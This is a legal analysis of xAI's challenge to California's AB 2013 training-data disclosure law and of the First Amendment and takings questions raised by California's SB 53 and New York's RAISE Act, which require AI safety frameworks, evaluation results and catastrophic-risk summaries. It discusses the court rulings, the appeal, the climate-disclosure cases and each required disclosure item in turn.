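xAI argued that a model is only as good as its data, so developers compete to find sources that their rivals lack. It gave the example of a model that answers legal questions. Many developers would use the courts' websites, but one might build a better model by also finding a less obvious collection or assembling old briefs on common legal questions. A rival that learned of the source could get the same data. xAI made a similar argument about the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them, which include removing duplicates and incomplete entries. It also said that its employees sign confidentiality terms and can open only the datasets they need, for as long as a project lasts.

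The rest of the claim follows from treating this information as property. Publication would end xAI's right to exclude others from it, which the company called a per se taking. xAI also argued that if the court weighed the *Penn Central* factors instead, all three would favor the company. AB 2013 offers no compensation, so xAI asked the judge to block the law.

Bernal's analysis stopped at the first step. He accepted that datasets, and details about them, could hypothetically be trade secrets. But the Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* quotes him as saying that xAI had instead offered "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets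 overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique, much larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way.

The motion has the same gap. Its key sentence begins "So long as xAI uses datasets that its competitors do not," which leaves open whether xAI uses such datasets. The legal example is about what some developer might do. The security measures show that xAI guards its information, but it could be guarding information its rivals already know.

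xAI can fix this by giving the judge evidence, under seal, about one valuable source. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote Bernal as ruling only on the complaint "as pled," so a better complaint could change the result.

Even then, xAI would have trouble with the later steps. *Monsanto* is an obstacle to the per se theory, and the argument about expectations depends on each model's date. xAI began developing its models in the spring of 2023 and released the first, Grok-1, that November, two months before a legislator introduced AB 2013. For that work, xAI can argue that it had no legal notice of the requirement. But the Governor signed the bill in September 2024, and xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 that July, knowing that it would have to describe their data. Its claim for those models is much weaker, except for any older secrets they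 still use.

xAI also argued that the law lacks a public purpose because it mainly helps competitors. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Monsanto*, and AB 2013's silence about compensation does not prove that xAI could get none in state court.

xAI's best takings argument concerns the character of the law. Unlike the Oregon law in *Stolfi*, AB 2013 makes every developer publish without an official first deciding that the public interest requires it.

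### Why Bernal called the summary commercial speech

xAI's First Amendment claim began with *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*. AB 2013 makes the company say something it would rather not say, so on this argument it regulates the content of speech and must pass strict scrutiny.

xAI also accused California of viewpoint discrimination, noting that AB 2013 exempts certain models used for security, aviation and defense but not, for example, a model for creative writing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, rightly finds this argument weak, because flying an aircraft is a function, not an opinion. xAI also cited a Senate analysis that said the summaries would help "identify and mitigate biases." The company inferred that the state wanted to change what its models say by pressuring it to change their training data.

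Bernal started with *Stolfi*. Because AB 2013 makes developers inform the public directly, he could not treat the summary as a report to the government, and strict scrutiny would apply unless the summary was commercial speech. He found that it probably was, because although a training-data summary doesn't propose a sale, it tells people about a product they may choose over its competitors or rely on for information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints his example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before trusting it. He saw nothing political in that, and he thought people were also entitled to use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias.

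On the legislature's motives, the harshest phrase xAI had quoted was about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." It came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. The phrase was not in the statute, and no legislator had said it.

Bias is still part of the case, since California itself argues on appeal that the summaries help people judge where a model's biases might come from. But concern about bias can be concern about accuracy, as when a hospital worries about a model trained mostly on one group of patients. Developers can also complete most of the summary without giving their own opinion of what counts as bias. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, social media companies could not avoid giving opinions of this kind, because the questions were about hate speech and disinformation.

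### A "distinct possibility" of winning

Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, the other test for commercial speech. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summary factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, and he thought AB 2013 was even further from that setting than earlier cases were.

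He wrote in his order that xAI was the party that wanted *Zauderer*, even though that test favors the state. The likely explanation is xAI's position, stated later that month in its *PhRMA v. O'Day* brief, that a compelled disclosure either qualifies for *Zauderer* or faces strict scrutiny.

Bernal's choice is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, which binds trial judges in California and does not limit *Zauderer* to deceptive advertising. If the choice was an error, it hurt the state, which can now ask the appeals court to uphold the result on the easier ground.

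Under *Central Hudson*, xAI argued that the summaries would be of little use to consumers, who care how well a model works and have little interest in what went into it. It said its model cards, which already report tests for traits such as political bias, were far more helpful than a list of datasets. It added that AB 2013 reaches back to models from 2022 that few people still use. Bernal answered that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries.

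The judge still found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would succeed, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions or that the law demands more than it needs to. But a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success.

This is the most vulnerable part of the order. California bears the burden of proof even at this stage, so a record too thin to show whether the law was justified should have counted against the state. Bernal acknowledged that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a sufficient interest, but wrote that litigation might reveal other state interests. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argues in its appeal that this is speculation and that curiosity was the only interest California had offered. The precedents help xAI here. In *Edenfield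 v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court said that courts applying this test may not substitute other interests for those a state has put forward.

California can reply that it offered more than curiosity as a reason, because the legislature wanted people to make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use. But Vermont could have made a similar argument about milk. The argument is convincing only when the state specifies those decisions, as Bernal did on California's behalf with the medical example.

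### 100 words or 100 pages?

xAI's third claim was that AB 2013 is too vague to follow. The statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point," and the company said it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" should run to 100 words or 100 pages. The twelve items are also only a minimum, since the summary must include them but is "not limited to" them. And the law refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, which xAI said is a much larger set.

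Bernal thought the list of items clarified the vague phrase before it, and that a list can give fair notice without being complete. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" easily throughout its complaint. That doesn't quite settle the question, because an engineer can use the word every day and still not know whether a copy of the public web counts as one dataset or millions. Bernal left the difference between training and development for later, when he would have evidence of how the industry uses the terms.

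xAI had also asked whether it must describe systems that it licenses from others. Bernal declined to decide, because the company hadn't alleged that it had any. He treated the whole challenge as limited to xAI's own circumstances, although its motion had also called the law vague on its face.

California's Attorney General could resolve much of the vagueness by publishing an example of an adequate summary. As of January 2026, he had issued no guidance and begun no enforcement, according to Sokhansanj. But the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement, so developers can't assume it will stay unenforced.

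### The appeal

xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, filed its opening brief in May. It called Bernal's order "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, and again asked for strict scrutiny. In its September reply, it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

California replied in July that information to help people choose between models is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state asked for a more lenient First Amendment test and said that xAI had still not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

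The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its argument that courts should relax their review of laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. The institute says xAI has not shown that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment under that standard. It took no such position on the takings claim. It asked the court to affirm "with respect to xAI's First Amendment claim," according to the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*.

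Bernal had found that a list of people with a reason to read the summaries was missing. A brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, supplied one. Parents may want to know whether a chatbot's training data included images of child abuse. Financial advisers have duties to their clients and may need to understand the tools they use. A company in a regulated industry may worry that an AI product will expose it to lawsuits. The last example has the best evidence. The brief cites announcements in which Microsoft and Google offered customers legal protection for using their AI products, which sellers would be unlikely to do if business customers didn't care about the risk.

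AI researchers and two policy groups filed another brief. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination," where a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. This answers xAI's claim that consumers need only test results well, because a contaminated test makes a model look better than it is. But none of AB 2013's twelve items is about test questions, and a developer that names its source as "the public internet" doesn't tell readers whether the model trained on them.

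At the argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is hard to answer for a law whose list of topics is open-ended. One possible limit is that the state may ask only for facts that bear on users' decisions, and must accept a general answer. The court can also treat parts of a disclosure law differently. Shortly before the argument, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but suspended duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

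The judges are deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but their choice of test will matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for strict scrutiny would put nearly any disclosure law at risk, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage beyond AB 2013. Strict scrutiny looks unlikely because a three-judge panel has to follow *Stolfi*. If the panel agrees with Bernal on *Central Hudson* but holds California to its burden of proof, xAI could win without the panel making new law about commercial speech.

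### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have posted

OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and sorts the data broadly into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to the summary, the company began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary also lists broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj describes Anthropic's summary as high-level and general too, but considers OpenAI's more general.

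These postings suggest that the burden is small, at least at this level of detail. OpenAI and Anthropic complied without suing, and xAI complied the day after it sued. xAI says that full compliance would mean locating and cataloging information about every dataset used for every model since 2022. That would be a large job, but nobody has yet required xAI to do it.

The postings also weaken the claim of secrecy. A competitor learns nothing from reading that a chatbot was trained on the public internet. Sokhansanj argues that if the Attorney General accepts summaries like OpenAI's, xAI would have to show that publishing a similar summary would harm it in a way that it didn't harm its competitors.

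But the same vagueness makes it harder for California to argue that the summaries help people make decisions. A buyer who compares these pages will find that the companies used much the same kinds of data, and will have little reason to prefer one model. As Popular AI explains, an artist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing may get a dataset to check and a range of dates, but no answer. If California demands more detail, the summaries become useful to buyers, but also to the companies' rivals.

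A summary such as "licensed news archives from 2015 to 2024, public code repositories, and no patient records" would help a hospital or a software company choose a model, and it names no suppliers. California would be wise to defend the law as requiring that level of detail, and to tell the court so before it asks.

### Do Europe's summaries give the secret away?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to summarize their training data using a European Commission template that is in some respects more specific than AB 2013. The template calls for the names of large public datasets and of the main web domains the developer scraped, but it allows a more general description of privately licensed data.

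Once a developer has published a fact for European regulators, the fact is no longer secret, so California's law would take nothing by requiring the developer to disclose it. This applies only to the facts and models covered by the European summary. A developer could still claim secrecy for the names of its private suppliers, which may be the most valuable part of the list, or for a model it doesn't offer in Europe.

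If five of xAI's competitors all report in their European summaries that they scraped the same domains, those domains are general knowledge in the field, and xAI would have to point to something else. The European summaries would be useful evidence for California where Bernal found xAI's case too abstract. They would not settle the First Amendment claim, because a company can object to repeating in California what it has already said elsewhere.

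### The twelve items, one by one

In its motion, xAI claimed as trade secrets the sources, purpose and types of its training data, the number of data points, and whether it bought or licensed the data. It claimed secrecy for the items on intellectual property, personal information, consumer information and data cleaning only if California requires more than a yes or no answer. Most of the items are harmless when a developer may answer briefly.

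| Item | A general answer | Likeliest objection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | "Public websites and licensed news archives" | Names tell rivals where to shop | High if California wants names |
| 2. How the data serve the system's purpose | "To improve answers about software" | Reveals strategy; unclear how much to explain | Moderate to high |
| 3. Number of data points | A broad range | Of little use to buyers; size may be secret | Moderate |
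| 4. Types of data points | "Text, images and audio" | Labels may reveal training methods | Moderate |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent | "Yes" | Readers may hear an admission | Low |
| 6. Bought or licensed | "Some of them" | Reveals business arrangements | Low |
| 7. Personal information | "Yes" | Little | Low |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | "No" | Little | Low |
| 9. Cleaning, and its purpose | "We removed duplicates and spam" | Methods may be secret; reasons may be opinions | High if California wants reasons in detail |
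| 10. Period of collection | "Since 2018" | Little | Low |
| 11. Date of first use | "Early 2024" | Of little use to buyers | Low to moderate |
| 12. Synthetic data | "Yes" | Little | Low |

The items on personal information are the safest from constitutional challenge. They call for a one-word factual answer, and people who type private matters into a chatbot have an obvious reason to want it. Requiring developers to disclose when they collected the data is nearly as safe, because the dates help users judge how old a model's knowledge may be.

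The sources of the data are the most valuable secret on the list. The phrase "sources or owners" lets the developer choose which to disclose, but for data from the open web, naming the sources is the only practical option, since no company could name the owners of millions of pages. Requiring developers to name every supplier would give xAI the concrete takings claim it has lacked so far. It might also put a developer in breach of a license that keeps the supplier's name confidential.

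Data cleaning raises a different problem because the statute requires the developer to state the purpose of the cleaning. "We removed duplicates to save computing time" is a plain fact about a product, but "We removed hateful posts and false claims about elections" reveals, or at least raises the question of, what the company considers hateful and false. This is close to what the Ninth Circuit would not let California demand in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A developer can probably avoid the problem by writing that it filtered out "low-quality and harmful material." If the state insisted on definitions of those terms, this requirement could lose the protection of the commercial speech doctrine altogether.

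The second item, on how the data serve the system's purpose, resembles Oregon's requirement to explain a price increase. Koh accepted that requirement partly because Oregon's lawyer said a few short phrases would be enough, and California should make the same concession. Under types of data, the statute requires developers to describe the labels in labeled datasets, which can reveal the abilities or faults a company was working on.

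The date on which a developer first used a dataset is unlikely to be much of a secret, but it is also hard to say who would use this information. A researcher might use it to work out which models share the same data, but a court might still find that purpose too slight to justify requiring disclosure.

If a court agreed with xAI about one or two items, it could bar California from requiring xAI to disclose them while leaving the rest in force.

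### A list of every work

Authors and artists often want a searchable list of the books, songs and pictures in a training set, which AB 2013 does not require. A law that required one would be much harder to defend against a constitutional challenge.

Bernal found that the summary was commercial speech because it informs people who may use the model. The first difficulty with requiring a list of works is that it would mainly inform copyright owners who may sue, most of whom are not potential customers. The state could argue that some business customers want to check for legal risk, but a yes-or-no answer on copyright and a statement about licenses would serve them nearly as well.

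A rival could also use the list to rebuild much of the dataset and copy the choices that made it good. xAI pointed out that courts hearing copyright suits against AI developers have issued orders to keep training data confidential. Those orders were weak support for its attack on a summary, because they protect the data themselves, but they would be strong evidence against a public list. Torruella made the same distinction in *Reilly*, where he was readier to accept a summary of ingredients than disclosure of the whole formula.

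The burden would also grow, because a developer can describe a web crawl in a sentence but may not know the title, author and copyright status of every page in it. A state could reduce these problems by requiring a developer to tell an author who asks, and no one else, whether it used a particular work. Rivals would then learn much less. Someone could still rebuild part of the list by sending thousands of requests, so the law would have to require proof of ownership.

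## Can a state make developers publish safety plans and evaluation results?

A state can probably make developers publish their test results and describe the safety rules they follow. A requirement that a company say how dangerous its own model is would be harder to defend constitutionally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require all three without clearly separating them.

Nobody seems to have sued over either law yet. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) discusses both, but the only AI lawsuit it describes is xAI's over AB 2013. The best guides to how a challenge would go are two Ninth Circuit rulings, one about websites that children use and one about climate change. The climate ruling came on November 9, 2026, nine days before the argument in xAI's appeal.

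### A score, a policy and a judgment

A developer might have to publish any of these statements about a new model:

- "In 200 attempts, the model broke into our test network 31 times."
- "We do not release a model that succeeds in more than 50 of those attempts."
- "We think this model is unlikely to help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack."

The score of 31 describes something that happened, so someone else could repeat the test or check the logs and show that the company had miscounted.

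Whether the company follows the rule about 50 attempts is also a matter of fact. But the number reflects a view about how much danger is acceptable, and a company that had no rule before the law would have to form such a view to comply.

The prediction about cyberattacks depends on what strangers will do with the model, how well their targets defend themselves, and what the company counts as serious. Two careful companies could disagree about the same 31 break-ins, as with the book ratings in *Book People*.

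The more opinion a required statement contains, the greater the constitutional risk. A forecast about society is hard to treat as commercial speech, and even harder to treat as purely factual. Measurement also takes some judgment, such as deciding what counts as a break-in, but that alone doesn't make the result an opinion. Greenhouse gas accounting involves many such choices, and the Ninth Circuit still treated the main figures as facts.

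### Reports on harm to children

California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, taking much of it from a British law. For each online service that children were likely to use, the Act required the company to assess in writing any risk of "material detriment" to children from the way it managed data. The company also had to plan how to reduce or remove the risks it found, and give the assessment to the Attorney General on request. Intentional violations carried penalties of up to $7,500 per child, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

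In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit kept California's assessment requirement blocked. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote *X Corp. v. Bonta* a few weeks later, applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies "opine on potential harm to children," which he considered a controversial subject. The law also made them "censors for the State," he wrote, because a company that thought content might harm children had to plan how to protect them from it. He concluded that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny because California could protect children without demanding "highly subjective opinions about content-related harms."

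Smith let NetChoice challenge the risk assessments on their face because they raised the same problem for every company. He did not think that was true of most of the act, and sent the rest back to the trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman. NetChoice then also argued that the act's definition of covered services depended on the services' content. Freeman granted a second injunction on March 13, 2025. California appealed, but a dispute over which services the act may cover doesn't reopen the 2024 ruling on risk assessments.

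The court judged the assessments by what companies would have to write, not by California's description of them as being about data practices. California should expect the same treatment if it defends SB 53 by calling a risk forecast a "result."

### Emissions figures and climate narratives

California's two climate disclosure laws, both signed in October 2023, differ in roughly the way that a test score differs from a risk judgment.

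SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion, an estimated 1,971 of them, to report the quantity of their greenhouse gas emissions every year under an existing accounting standard. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions come from the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers nearly all other emissions connected with the business, such as those from suppliers' factories, employees' commutes and customers' use of its products.

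SB 261 applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, an estimated 2,675 of them. Every two years they must publish a report, mainly in prose, on how climate change threatens their finances and what they have done about it. The report follows an international task force's template, which has four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over California's SB 253 and SB 261 in 2024. On August 13, 2025, Judge Otis Wright of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to suspend either law. But he rejected California's broadest defense, that the required disclosures were like securities filings and so escaped the First Amendment, because the laws reached any company with enough revenue and California also wanted them to reduce emissions (*Order Denying Plaintiffs’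 Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). He reviewed SB 253 under *Zauderer* and SB 261 under intermediate scrutiny, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit’s January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*, and thought California would probably win on both.

The business groups appealed and asked the Supreme Court for emergency relief. On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but did not suspend SB 253. The court gave no reasons, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025) notes, so it is unclear whether the judges thought SB 261 was unconstitutional or just wanted to avoid harm in the meantime. The groups then withdrew their request to the Supreme Court.

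At the argument on January 9, 2026, the judges asked about the distinction between standardized data and narratives that depend on judgment, and repeatedly returned to Scope 3. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen asked California's lawyer about sending the case back to decide whether the rest of SB 253 could stand without Scope 3, according to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*.

### The November 2026 ruling

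Nguyen wrote the majority opinion in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which treated the duties differently:

| Duty | Commercial speech? | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions (SB 253) | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | Valid |
| Scope 3 emissions (SB 253) | No | Strict scrutiny | Invalid |
| Climate-risk report (SB 261) | No | Strict scrutiny | Invalid |

The Scope 1 and 2 figures describe a company's own operations, and investors can use them. Nguyen compared them to product warnings for investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her observation that no company has to "assign moral significance to its emissions." California had a substantial interest in informing investors and in cutting emissions. It supported the second interest with studies that found similar reporting duties reduced emissions by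 about 7 to 8 percent. Like Koh in *Stolfi*, Nguyen did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied.

Scope 3 figures are also numerical, but they measure other parties' emissions. A company would have to collect data from its suppliers and customers or use industry averages. The majority doubted that either would be accurate enough to justify the disclosure requirement, and thought the figures too remote from investors' decisions.

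All three judges agreed that SB 261 was probably invalid. The court reasoned that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their strategy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It saw these as "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject (quoted in Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws.

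The reasoning on SB 261 is hard to reconcile with ordinary securities law. A public company's annual report has to describe the material risks to its business, which often means guessing about lawsuits and new regulations. The long tradition of requiring those reports may make the requirement constitutional, but no such tradition supports California's AI laws.

The ruling is preliminary and may change. A petition for rehearing was due around November 23, and Wright still has to decide whether SB 253 can survive without Scope 3. For now, the ruling binds trial judges in California but not those in New York, who would hear a challenge to the RAISE Act. New York's trial judges follow the Second Circuit, which thought in *Volokh* that a neutral duty to publish a policy would pass constitutional review. Judge Cronan's ruling on the Stop Hiding Hate Act also favors New York. Courts in the two states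 could therefore rule differently on the same sentence in their AI statutes.

### Publishing a safety framework

California's best argument is that a safety framework is a set of operating rules. The company has to follow the framework, so requiring it to write one regulates conduct, much as requiring a factory to have an emergency plan does. Publishing the framework tells the public what those rules are. This description fits well for the parts of a framework that cover who can access the model weights or when outside testers come in.

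A challenger would compare SB 53's list of topics with SB 261's template, which asked about governance, risk management and targets. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says the SB 53 framework must explain, among other things, how a company "identifies, assesses, and mitigates catastrophic risks." A developer that thinks warnings of AI catastrophe are exaggerated must still write a plan for preventing one, under headings the state chose. The challenger could also cite the design-code case, where the court objected to the "forced creation" of opinions as well as their disclosure.

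This is a serious argument, but the laws require different kinds of disclosure. SB 261 concerned how the outside world might affect a company's finances. A safety framework describes what the company does with its own product, which is much closer to the "own operations" rationale on which the Scope 1 and 2 disclosure requirement survived. The developer can also write that it thinks the risks are remote.

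The required topic most open to constitutional challenge is the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would become dangerous. But a developer can write a threshold as a commitment to add certain safeguards if a model passes a certain test, without saying much about the dangers AI poses to the world. New York's "in detail" requirement makes a short answer riskier.

It is also unclear whether a framework is commercial speech at all. Koh relied on information about particular drugs on the market, while a framework covers the whole company, including models that nobody can buy yet. Nguyen's opinion gives California another argument, because information about a company's own operations can count as commercial speech if it bears on investment. Investors would certainly care if someone stole a developer's most valuable model. But the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53*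 (2025) are about catastrophic risk and public safety, so an argument about investors may look like an afterthought.

### Reporting test results

A model's score on its developer's own test is the closest AI equivalent to a Scope 1 emissions figure. The developer ran the test on its own model and, if the model is for sale, buyers can learn something about it from the score.

SB 53, however, requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the results of those assessments," as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) puts it. A result could be a score, or it could be the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. California would be safer from a constitutional challenge if it accepted a report that lists the tests, the scores, the thresholds in the company's framework and whether the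 model crossed any of them, because all of these are settled facts by the time the company writes the report.

The AI figures would still be harder to defend than emissions figures. Companies count greenhouse gases under a shared standard, whereas AI developers can choose different tests and run them in different ways. California also had studies showing that emissions reporting works, but SB 53 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The state would have to rely on common sense, as Oregon did in *Stolfi*, or on experts who can explain how they use published evaluations to find mistakes.

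The Scope 3 ruling also suggests that requiring a company to report a number is not always constitutionally safe. If a state required a developer that lets people download its models to report how many cyberattacks other people had carried out with them, the developer would have to estimate conduct it could not observe, much as a carmaker reporting Scope 3 emissions has to estimate its customers' driving.

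### Summarizing catastrophic risk

The duty to summarize risk assessments is the part of both laws most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. To say how likely a model is to contribute to a biological attack, a developer has to guess whether someone will try to build a weapon, whether the model would help more than a textbook, and whether the attempt would work. The answer depends on other people's conduct, as Scope 3 emissions figures do, and is a prediction, as is much of the SB 261 report.

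California could reply that whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a factual question, even if nobody is sure of the answer yet, whereas how a company ought to respond to climate change is partly a question of values. That difference is real, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the glyphosate warning in *Wheat Growers* over a scientific dispute, so requiring a company to publish a risk judgment can raise First Amendment problems even when the judgment isn't ideological.

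The state could also argue that the company is only reporting a historical fact: what its own assessment concluded. That can't be enough by itself, because a state could turn any compelled opinion into a fact by putting "our assessment is" in front of it. A company in the design-code case could have used the same wording. The argument works better when a company already makes the assessment for its own purposes. But SB 53 requires a large developer to assess catastrophic risks whether or not it wants to, because its framework must cover them.

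The censorship half of the design-code ruling, at least, applies poorly to SB 53. Smith was worried about companies hiding lawful content from children, whereas SB 53 covers weapons, serious crimes and models that escape control. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments also excluded risks from information that a model outputs in much the same form as a public source.

The confidential summaries of risks from internal use are also vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Koh's preferred approach to government reports would help California defend them, but it was not part of her holding in *Stolfi*. The design-code ruling weighs against California because the court applied strict scrutiny even though the assessments in that case also went to the state only on request.

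### Saying who else tested the model

The easiest safety disclosure to defend is how much third-party evaluators were involved. The developer knows this, and "none" would be a complete answer. Some readers will take "none" as a sign of carelessness, but the developer can explain that it has a large testing team of its own.

The yearly audit report that Illinois requires is a harder case, because the company may disagree with what it has to publish. But readers are unlikely to mistake the auditor's opinion for the company's, and public companies already publish their auditors' opinions alongside their accounts.

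| What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require | Kind of statement | Closest precedent | Exposure in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company secures weights and uses outside testers | Policy | *Volokh*; Scope 1 and 2 | Low to moderate |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Policy containing a judgment | SB 261 | Moderate |
| Test scores, and whether the model crossed a threshold | Score | Scope 1 and 2 | Low |
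| The company's view of how likely a catastrophe is | Judgment | Design code; SB 261 | High |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Fact about the company's conduct | Scope 1 and 2 | Low |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Mostly judgment | Design code | Moderate to high |

### Does it help that developers choose their own words?

Defenders of SB 53 can point out that the state doesn't supply the wording of the disclosures. Developers pick their own tests, set their own thresholds and write their own reports, and many published system cards before any law required them to.

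Letting companies choose their own words has not done much to help states defend disclosure laws in the Ninth Circuit. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the design code and SB 261 all let companies do so, and the companies won each time. This makes sense if the objection is to having to give an opinion, because a company may feel more exposed writing about a contested subject in its own voice than printing a notice from the government.

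The freedom to choose methods should count for more. SB 261 tied companies to one framework for thinking about climate risk. SB 53 lets a developer decide what to measure and which results would be concerning, so the report reflects less of the state's viewpoint. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. SB 53 mostly follows that advice, except that the state wrote the definition of catastrophic risk.

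Voluntary publication both helps and hurts the state's case. It shows that the burden is light, and it makes it hard for a company to say that publishing its test results would betray its beliefs. But a company can still object to being forced to say what it has said freely, because it loses the right to stop or to change the subject. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger would also ask why California needs a law if developers already publish. The state could answer that, without a law, developers can leave out an embarrassing test or delay publication until after release, and it should collect examples of this.

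### Could the risk summaries survive strict scrutiny?

Laws requiring developers to publish safety plans and evaluation results are more likely to survive strict scrutiny than the laws that have failed so far, but their chances are still not good. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The parties would argue over whether the requirement is narrowly tailored, and *Sanchez* shows which alternatives a court would suggest.

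One alternative was for the state to estimate emissions itself. California can do that at least roughly from public data, but it can't test an unreleased AI model unless the developer gives it access. Another alternative was to offer incentives for voluntary reporting. For AI, that would leave out the developers least willing to disclose information, and theirs may be the information the public most needs.

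For SB 261, the court also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly. The AI equivalent would be to ban the release of models that fail a state safety test. Such a law would compel less speech than a disclosure requirement, though most developers would much prefer disclosure. The state would also need to know which tests matter, and one reason to require developers to publish is to learn this.

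California would still have to prove that publishing the summaries makes a catastrophe less likely. Its case is stronger in one respect than it was for SB 261, which did not require companies to act on the risks they described. A large AI developer must follow its published framework, and outsiders can use the transparency report to check whether it did. This is a good reason to require developers to publish tests, thresholds and decisions, but a much weaker reason to make them say how worried they are, which is the requirement most likely to trigger strict scrutiny.

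### What developers may black out

The redaction clauses in both laws resolve most takings claims, but they also narrow the duty to publish. A full report on a biological evaluation might show an attacker which questions the model answers best, and the developer can redact that information.

Redaction doesn't help a company that objects to giving an opinion, because the company can remove secrets from its risk summary but can't withhold the summary itself. Heavy redaction would also weaken the state's case. If most reports have their scores blacked out, California will struggle to show that they inform anybody.

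Requiring a company to explain each redaction also compels speech, but the explanation is a factual account of the company's own document and hard to call controversial. The greater risk is that the company could be penalized for a redaction it considers necessary and the state does not. Keeping the unredacted text helps because a judge could inspect it in private.

### False statements about risk

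SB 53 contains two bans on materially false or misleading statements, both in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. One covers statements about catastrophic risk, and the other, which applies only to large developers, covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. *Zauderer* has no bearing on either ban because both restrict what a company says.

Both bans are plainly valid for statements that help sell a product. But the ban on false statements about risk also covers statements outside advertising and the documents the law requires, so it could reach a chief executive's newspaper article about whether AI will end the world. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected speech. California would have to show that a lie about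 catastrophic risk causes the kind of harm that fraud or perjury causes, which seems plausible if a regulator or customer relied on the lie.

The good-faith exception, which legislators added late according to the California State Assembly analysis, removes many of the hard cases. It resembles securities law's treatment of opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer that writes "we believe this model is safe" and is mistaken should face little risk of liability, but it would have a poor defense if it had hidden a failed test.

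But preventing deception may not also justify the reporting duties. In *Sanchez*, California argued that some companies advertised themselves as greener than they were, but the court found that the record didn't show companies routinely misleading people about climate change. To make the same argument about AI, the state would need examples of developers whose public claims about safety did not match their test results.

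## Can the government make developers report safety incidents?

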